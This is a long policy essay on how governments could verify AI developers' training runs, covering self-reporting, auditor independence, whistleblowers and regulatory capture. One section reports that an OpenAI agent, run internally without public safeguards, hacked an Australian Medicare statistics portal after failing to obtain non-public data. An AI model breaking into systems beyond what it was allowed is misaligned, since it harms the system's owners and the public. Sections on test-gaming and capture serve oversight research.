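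Internal models leave the fewest traces because no customer sees them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. Anyone tracking this would need the date when most staff gained access to each model, which only the company has.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

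The testing organisation METR obtained such dates in 2026, when Anthropic let it study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and training compute figures for each area of research. No outsider is known to have had this much access to a frontier developer's research data before.

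METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast instead.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. METR also read a private version, which differed from the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two, and the company added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

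A regulator checking the public sentence for false statements would have found none, because 1.97 is less than two. But the sentence led readers to think the figure was lower than the evidence supported, and METR's correction came twelve weeks later. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

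Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a legitimate concern, since the public might be worse off if publishing the details did speed up competitors.

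The reason for not publishing the full report is less convincing when a public body that can keep it confidential asks to see it. On 27 November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the complete report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He argued that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

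A regulator with legal powers could compel firms to provide information instead of relying on their cooperation. The EU's AI Office can demand documents. The US Federal Trade Commission sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify in a consumer protection inquiry in October, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a commentary on METR's findings, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company. These bodies would still need to know what to ask for, and METR's list of the kinds of evidence it saw but could not publish is a good start.

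METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was not looking for a hidden training run and did not find one. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was probably the most useful part of the exercise for a regulator trying to work out what a cluster is for, and the company was able to end it.

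### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, hacked an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent hacked the portal after failing to get non-public data from one agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

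| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

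The first and longest delay was the 54 days in which OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. Its security team found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. A law requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery would not have shortened that delay, but it would have removed most of the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

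OpenAI also chose where to send the news, and it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered to brief the agency's staff, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. The government was therefore responsible for the last nine days of the delay, from the email to the prime minister's office.

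The consequences were small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, not medical records. He called the delay in reporting "utterly unacceptable" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The breach showed that an agency can depend on a company even for evidence on the agency's own computers, although, like METR's work, it did not expose a hidden training run. Services Australia ran the server that the agent entered, and it seems to have learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, about as long as a frontier training run.

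### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Outside auditors are the usual check on self-reporting, and the six companies in the White House accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December. The best evidence on whether outside auditors tell the truth comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different system and kept the rest on the old one.

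Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from their chimneys, while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

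Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more honest under the new one, where their income didn't depend on the plant. Dishonest people were therefore not the main problem. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

The table applies the same three tests to AI.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
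|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A central fund | Engineers who repeat some measurements |
| White House accord, 2026 | The AI company | Presumably the AI company | The published commitments name nobody |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, by granting access | METR took no payment | METR's own colleagues; redactions prevent most outside checks |

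The accord resembles Gujarat's old system on all three points. It also gives the auditors a different task, which is "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore do the job well without ever adding up the compute used in a training run.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but still depended on it in other ways. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

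The comparison with Gujarat is arguably unfair to METR, a nonprofit whose reputation depends on candour and which has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once. In May METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. An environmental consultant in Surat who criticised a client this way would soon have lost all their clients. But the accord does not stop a company that dislikes such reviews from choosing a more lenient auditor.

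A government could copy the Gujarat reforms at little cost by charging developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself, and having a second team recalculate some of the results. Suppose auditors submit compute figures for 12 training runs and the second team recalculates three chosen at random. If one figure were false, the team would have a 25% chance of checking it, and if four were false, it would have about a 75% chance of checking at least one. A regulator could also look for a cluster of reported totals just below 10^26 FLOP, like the cluster of readings just below Gujarat's pollution limit, but there are so few frontier models that it would take years to tell a pattern from chance.

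Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat because few firms can audit a frontier developer, and many of their staff know people at the developers. The work is also less routine than measuring emissions from a chimney. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The method for counting chip-hours changes less from one model to the next, so compute is one of the easier things for an auditor to check.

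### Monitored and unmonitored days

Accurate measurements can still mislead if the people being measured know when to expect them. Many American particle pollution monitors run only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare the air around these monitors on the days they were on and off.

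The six-day schedule makes this a good natural experiment. Each monitoring day falls on a different weekday from the last, so weekly patterns in traffic and factory work average out, and the weather has no six-day cycle. If nobody reacted to the monitoring, pollution should be the same on monitored and unmonitored days. Zou found it was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the difference was larger when a city risked breaking the federal limits.

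The 1.6% gap is small, and satellite data can't show which factories polluted less on monitored days. Local governments may have taken part, since they were more likely to issue air quality warnings on those days. They had a motive, because a city that breaks the limits faces stricter rules.

For AI, the finding supports keeping continuous records and letting the regulator choose which days to examine. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and California's quarterly summaries both have dates that the company knows beforehand. A company would have less room to prepare if it kept a complete log of the year's computing jobs and an inspector checked a few weeks of it without notice. Zou's study can't show how much an AI developer would change its behaviour for an audit, and a company running a three-month job on 100,000 chips is less free than a factory to pause for a day.

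### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from the 2009 model year with software that recognised an official emissions test. In the test, a car runs through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. The software checked signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on when these signs matched a test, and turned the controls down on the road.

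The company's cheating came to light through researchers who had not suspected it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, thought American diesel cars were cleaner than European ones and wanted to show that cleaner diesels were possible. It paid a team at West Virginia University about $70,000 to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed when tested on rollers at California's own laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road.

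The researchers had found a discrepancy but not its cause. Over the next year Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and kept pressing the company for an explanation. California and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it gave one. In early September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the cheating software, and the company later put the worldwide figure at about 11 million.

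California's regulator had the skills to repeat the test and the power to withhold permission, and it probably needed both to uncover the software. The European Commission's research centre had already measured excessive emissions from diesel cars on the road in 2011, but no European authority went on to find the software.

An AI regulator can copy only part of this. A university could hire a Jetta and test it on the road, but it has no similar access to a frontier training run. The nearest equivalent would be to compare the developer's compute figure with a measurement the developer did not make, such as the electricity delivered to the site or the cloud provider's record of chip-hours. The earlier calculations show that this comparison might be wrong by a factor of two or three, so it would miss a small understatement but could catch one as large as Volkswagen's.

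### The case for relying on firms

Even so, any workable system will rely heavily on self-reporting. A developer can prepare a notice of a training run in a few hours, and the agency has to do almost nothing, while an analyst can need weeks to work out the same facts from permits and power records. The developer also has far better information, especially about its utilisation.

Companies sometimes disclose more than the law requires. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's August report, Anthropic disclosed that the software screening Claude's conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months, which the company had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised that the company had admitted so many mistakes, though he added that this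 assumed it had not left out the worst. A regulator that punished every admission would probably receive fewer of them.

A duty to report training runs also means that a company can no longer legally stay silent about them. Somebody must sign the figure it gives, and a false figure is an offence. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, even if the agency had no power to demand an answer. The engineer or lawyer who prepares the figure therefore has a personal reason to refuse to falsify it.

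EU fines can rise with a company's turnover, while California's SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Penalties also deter only lies that someone might discover, and they don't apply to true statements that leave out the important part. Gujarat's auditors could lose their licences for false reports, but most seem to have judged, correctly, that nobody would check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* accepts self-reporting as an early step towards verification but concludes that it doesn't replace outside oversight.

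### Whistleblowers

A company's own staff are best placed to contradict its account. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. An employee also helped to end the Volkswagen case. According to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty, he told California's regulator about the software in August 2015, against his superiors' instructions.

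Firms cannot easily hide a frontier training run from their staff. Hundreds of people may work on one, and any engineer who can see the job list can estimate its size. Whether they would tell a regulator depends partly on how well the law protects them if they do.

California's SB 53 has protected some AI developers' employees who report problems since January 2026. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower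 law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government.

SB 53 does not require a company to announce a training run, so an engineer who revealed one would usually not be reporting a violation. She might break her confidentiality agreement without gaining any whistleblower protection.

Europe's rules fit the problem better, because failing to notify the Commission is itself a violation. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former employees and suppliers' staff as well as current employees. A company that dismisses someone who has made a report has to prove that it had another reason. An engineer in San Francisco could use the Commission's reporting tool, but she might find it hard to enforce European employment protections against an American employer.

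### Securities filings and suppliers' records

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business accurately, and investors can sue over important errors in its registration statement even if nobody intended to deceive them. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and it forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting the agency. A reward of this size could make up for a lost job even at an AI engineer's salary.

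These protections cover what matters to investors. A developer that overstated its compute to impress shareholders would clearly be in trouble, but if it reported its spending truthfully and didn't mention a particular training run, it might not have misled anyone in the legal sense.

Suppliers can give more specific information. The UN board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider verifies the notice before making the chips available. The regulator would then have accounts of the same training run from two companies, each of which would risk a penalty by lying.

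Tax collection suggests how much a second source of information can help. The US Internal Revenue Service (2022) estimated that in 2014–2016 Americans failed to report about 1% of wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from. They failed to report 55% of income that nobody else reports, such as the takings of many small businesses. The second source can't explain the whole gap, because these types of income differ in other ways and withholding also helps. But the rate was only about 6% for dividends and pensions, which payers report but often don't withhold tax from.

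No US law in force gives an AI regulator this second account of domestic training runs. The suppliers aren't always independent, either. Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and own stakes in it, so they would lose money if a regulator stopped Anthropic's training. When Google trains its own models in its own data centres, there is no outside cloud provider to ask, so a regulator that doubted Google's figures would have to start with the electricity utility.

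## How does an agency come to share the industry's view?

Regulators may go easy on an industry, usually without being bribed, because they hope to work in it one day, admire the people who do, or have nobody else to ask for information. There is good evidence of this from patents and aviation. People also move between AI agencies and AI companies, and the agencies depend on the companies for access to models, but nobody has shown that either fact led an agency to overlook a training run.

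### Concentrated stakes

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He gave the example of American quotas on imported oil, which he thought cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. Few voters would study oil policy to save $25, while the oil companies had a strong incentive to campaign for the quotas.

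His evidence included truck weight limits from the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate the idea with it. Later economists found Stigler's claim too sweeping. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that powerful interests distort regulation, but denies that this always makes regulation worse than the problem it addresses.

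The same imbalance exists in AI. If an agency overlooks a training run, one developer gets the whole benefit, while any added risk is spread over the public. But many of the industries Stigler described wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, whereas a developer that would rather not report a run wants a rule that nobody enforces. Stigler also wrote mostly about voters, parties and legislatures, and an official handling an awkward case has different motives.

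### An official who can keep quiet

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) modelled an agency's choice to report or hide what it finds. In their model, Congress pays a monopoly whose true costs only the monopoly knows. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the costs are low, which would let Congress pay less. It cannot invent proof, but it can hide proof and say it found nothing. An official with a developer's computing logs would be in a similar position.

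Suppose she finds a violation, and her silence is worth 100 to the developer. The developer would spend up to 100 to get it, but she would receive less than it spends, because a secret payment is risky and a favour is worth less to her than cash. If each 1 she receives costs the developer 1 + λ, she has no financial reason to stay silent as long as:

reward for reporting ≥ 100 ÷ (1 + λ)

The table uses invented values of λ for three kinds of offer.

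| What the developer offers | Cost to the developer of each 1 she receives | Reward needed if silence is worth 100 | Reward needed if silence is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, with a high risk of prosecution | 4 | 25 | 10 |
| Gifts and favours | 2 | 50 | 20 |
| A well-paid job later | 1.25 | 80 | 32 |

A job is the easiest inducement for a developer to offer an official, because the developer gets useful work in return and has little to hide. Hiring former officials is usually legal, though some must wait before taking the job or stay out of certain cases. A civil servant normally earns the same salary whether or not she reports a violation.

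Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should respond by reducing what the firm can gain from the agency's silence, with the effect shown in the last column. For an AI law, this could mean a smaller penalty for failing to report a training run, but that would also deter developers less. The largest EU fines, which could exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, give a developer equally strong reasons to comply and to want a friendly official.

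A developer may not have to offer officials anything to influence them. Suppose an American official earns the ordinary federal maximum of $195,200 and could earn $500,000 at an AI company. If she thinks reporting a violation would reduce her chance of getting such a job by ten percentage points, and she would stay in it for five years, reporting would cost her about $152,000 in expected pay. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm that deals with one short-lived group of agency experts after another. In that situation, current officials could infer what to expect from the firm's past hiring, without anyone making a promise.

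If an official kept quiet about violations she found, her superiors would find it hard to notice. If one developer in five had broken the rule and an honest search found the proof 60% of the time, an honest official would report nothing in 88% of her cases, so a single empty report would be very weak evidence that an official was hiding something. Even after 20 checks, an honest official would have about an 8% chance of having found nothing, and an AI agency might take years to make that many.

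The model is highly simplified. It assumes that Congress wants the truth, so it doesn't cover officials whose political superiors tell them not to look. It also treats the agency as one person. If five people had seen the logs, the developer would need all five to stay silent, and an offer worth 50 in total would come to only 10 each.

### Shared culture and too much information

An official can also take the industry's side without gaining anything from it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, James Kwak (2013) tried to explain why American financial regulators trusted the banks' view of risk before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators are more likely to accept an argument from people who belong to their own group, have higher status, or move in the same social circles. A regulator influenced in this way believes she was persuaded by the better argument.

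This is difficult to test because the industry sometimes has the better argument. A developer's engineer who explains that a cluster is running small experiments may be right. If Kwak is right, officials should check such an explanation less carefully when it comes from a famous laboratory than from an unknown company.

Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how companies can gain influence over an agency even if its staff have no sympathy for them. An American agency that proposes a rule must consider the comments it receives, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency ignored an important one. Companies can therefore submit as much technical material as they like, and the agency has to deal with it. Groups with less money cannot keep up, so they drop out, and the agency ends up arguing mainly with the industry.

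The same could happen with a request for computing records. If a developer answered with 50,000 pages, an analyst reading 200 pages a day would need 250 working days, about a year, to finish. The training run would have ended long before then. An agency could reduce the problem by asking for a standard table of jobs and chip-hours, but only if someone there knew what the table should contain.

### A test for capture

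These theories make it easy to see capture everywhere. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They use the word only for regulation that repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's efforts could plausibly have caused the move.

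The hypothetical director whose old colleagues persuaded him that a training run was exempt would meet much of this standard. The law required a notice, he did not ask for one, and the companies had argued for that result. But the standard requires a pattern, so he would have to keep accepting such arguments, and someone would have to know about the conversations.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. An AI office that examined ten developers properly but was too lenient with an eleventh would be weakly captured, and closing it would make matters worse.

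### Patent examiners and SEC lawyers

Good tests of the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and its industry, need many similar decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) uses decisions from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and many later join the law firms that file applications. The paper compares how examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms.

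Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners approved weaker applications.

The most revealing result is that examiners were lenient even towards firms that never hired them. A secret deal could explain favours to a future employer, but it is unlikely to explain favours to several firms at once. The examiners seem to have been protecting their chances of a job at any of these firms, as in the example of the official and the $500,000 job.

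*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases. It found that lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, apparently because hard-won cases showed employers their skill. There were some signs of leniency only among lawyers based in Washington.

An AI analyst might also impress future employers by uncovering something hard to find. But a law firm that hires a tough SEC lawyer was usually not the target of her cases, and may gain clients from her reputation. An analyst who exposes an unreported training run has embarrassed one of the few companies that could employ her to do similar work. The patent study is therefore probably the closer comparison for an analyst who wants to join a developer. Auditors, cloud providers and foreign governments might value her more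 highly than a developer would.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work. Boeing had around 1,500 employees in this programme when it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

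In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because faulty readings from a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that Boeing had not sent the FAA's certification engineers documents describing it. Key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training did not know about it.

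Deception is part of the explanation. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Limited capacity is another part, since a few dozen people could not check the work of 1,500. The FAA also did not choose the arrangement alone, because Congress had encouraged it to delegate more.

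There is also evidence of capture. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of a House committee, describes FAA managers who overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, in disputes over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on a different Boeing aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the certification staff who answered reported possible undue pressure. These staff worked for Boeing but were supposed to represent the FAA.

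The FAA was also slow to act after it had good evidence. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It expected that pilots who knew about the fault could handle it, but the second crash came less than five months after the first.

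No AI agency has given developers' staff this kind of legal authority, but an agency without engineers could drift towards it by asking a developer's own employees to decide which jobs in a log belonged to the same run. Like Boeing's engineers, those employees would know the work better than anyone but would also have a reason to please their employer.

### Evidence on AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of how companies influence American policy. Most interviewees were researchers or worked at think tanks or advocacy groups. Two were current or former congressional staff, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

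| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct contact | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts measure how often experts thought of a channel, so they do not show how well it works. Some interviewees thought the revolving door was already widespread in Congress, while others did not yet see it as a major problem. One expected it to grow once regulators had rules to interpret, because a company's fortunes could then depend on how an agency read a single line of law.

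Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. Their main worry was that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. They spoke less about enforcement than about the content of the rules, probably because no government was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. The study is therefore better evidence on how a reporting duty gets written than on how officials respond to a suspicious power record.

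Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a much more alarming conclusion and call for treating capture as an emergency. They sorted the tactics in 100 news articles into 27 types and counted 249 instances. Ten of these instances involved people moving between government and industry, with six in the United States, three in the UK and one in France. In four of the ten, officials still owned a stake in a company while in office.

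How the researchers chose the articles made a large difference to the results. They drew 25 from their own collection, and 24% of these mentioned the revolving door. They found the other 75 through a systematic search for Reuters coverage, and only 5% of these mentioned it. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Two people read each article, and in 35 of the 100 they initially had not picked a single tactic in common. They settled their differences by discussion.

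Birhane and colleagues provide a useful catalogue of industry tactics, but they acknowledge that they do not measure how much capture occurs. They count a government that repeats the industry's arguments as an instance of capture, whereas Carpenter and Moss would also want to see a decision that harmed the public.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of Wagner's theory using 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group. But in comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

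The result is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm AI rule-makers with research in their public comments. We can learn less from it about the other ways companies supply information. A company's most valuable evidence is often its own unpublished data, which needs no citation. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has great advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. The comments don't cover what companies tell an agency during an investigation either.

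### Staff and access to models

It is easy to document that staff move between AI companies and government institutes. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British institute. None of these moves is evidence of favouritism, and Christiano and Irving were well known for research on the dangers of AI.

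An agency that rejected everyone who had worked in the industry would have hardly anyone who could read a training log. For this reason, Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A former options trader at the SEC might have quickly caught Madoff's fraud.

Technical staff may also change what an agency wants. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may have seen that those proposals would not work, or they may have seen the matter as their former colleagues did, and an outsider could not tell which from the decision alone.

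Agencies depend more directly on companies for access to models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British institute also relies on the companies' cooperation. A company that disliked a report could delay access to its next model, offer less access or stop cooperating. METR has acknowledged that it faces the same risk.

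An agency in this position has a reason not to search for unreported training, because searching would treat its partners as suspects and could harm the model testing its reputation depends on. This is an inference from the agency's incentives. There is no public record of an AI agency dropping such a search to protect its access, and CAISI has no legal duty to carry one out.

Some recent behaviour suggests that regulators do not always share the industry's view. The EU's AI Office quickly sent its first formal requests for information, and the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Both agencies can compel an answer, so they have less to lose than an institute that must ask for one.

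The table applies Carpenter and Moss's test to these cases and to xAI's turbines.

| Case | Did decisions move towards the industry's interest? | Did the industry bring this about? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Yes, examiners granted more patents to future and possible employers | The prospect of jobs probably did; the study does not show that firms asked for favours |
| Boeing and the FAA | Yes, managers overruled specialists | Boeing lobbied and withheld information, but Congress and a lack of staff also contributed |
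| xAI in Mississippi | Yes, the regulator allowed turbines without permits, and a judge later rejected its reading of the law | Unknown; the regulator may simply have misread the law |
| Model access at the AI institutes | No known decision | Companies could apply pressure, but no public evidence shows that they have |

Accusations of capture can do harm when the evidence is this thin. Wei and colleagues warn that such accusations can be premature or counterproductive while a government is still debating its rules. An official who expects to be accused whenever she phones a developer may stop calling, even though a short call is sometimes the quickest way to learn that a suspicious load comes from running a chatbot rather than training a model.

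### Could new AI laws make capture worse?

Some critics of AI regulation accept most of the theory of capture but treat it as a reason to avoid AI-specific laws. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for one technology usually end up favouring its largest companies, which have the most to gain from shaping them. He would rather rely on general laws, such as those on fraud and injury, which courts have applied to new inventions for centuries.

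The economist Sam Peltzman argues that rules that may do good overall can still favor large companies over small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that large drug companies can afford the tests the US government requires much more easily than small ones can. The banking reforms of 2010 likewise drove many smaller banks out of business.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks capture often happens without corruption, because regulators in a complex field find it hard not to defer to the companies' experts. He also worries that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could press a central AI regulator to protect their work from competition. He proposes competing private regulators instead, though he concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out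 rivals.

These objections apply most strongly to a licence, which an agency can refuse, delay or make expensive. A duty to report a training run gives an agency far fewer favours to grant. Reporting takes little work, and the agency cannot use it to keep a newcomer out of the market. General laws are a poor substitute for reporting, because a court hearing an injury case will learn of the training run months or years after it ended.

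Even a simple reporting duty leaves the agency some decisions that developers would want to influence. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on a model's original training run and 2 × 10^25 FLOP on having another model write its training text. If the agency counts both, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over a reporting threshold of 10^26. If the agency accepts the developer's argument that generating the text is a separate project, the developer has nothing to report. The agency could settle the question in a private letter, and other developers would have good reason to ask for the same answer.

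## When does a government prefer not to look?

A government may prefer not to know about a training run even if no developer has asked it to look away. It may want the jobs, or a lead over a rival country, and expect only trouble from evidence that would force it to act. There is good evidence from bank supervision that officials hold back for such reasons. The evidence in AI is thinner and comes mostly from the United States, where the White House has tightened its control of the main testing agency and the Commerce Department has faced criticism over a company suspected of smuggling chips. Nobody has shown that a training run stayed hidden because of either.

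### An honest agency under a reluctant government

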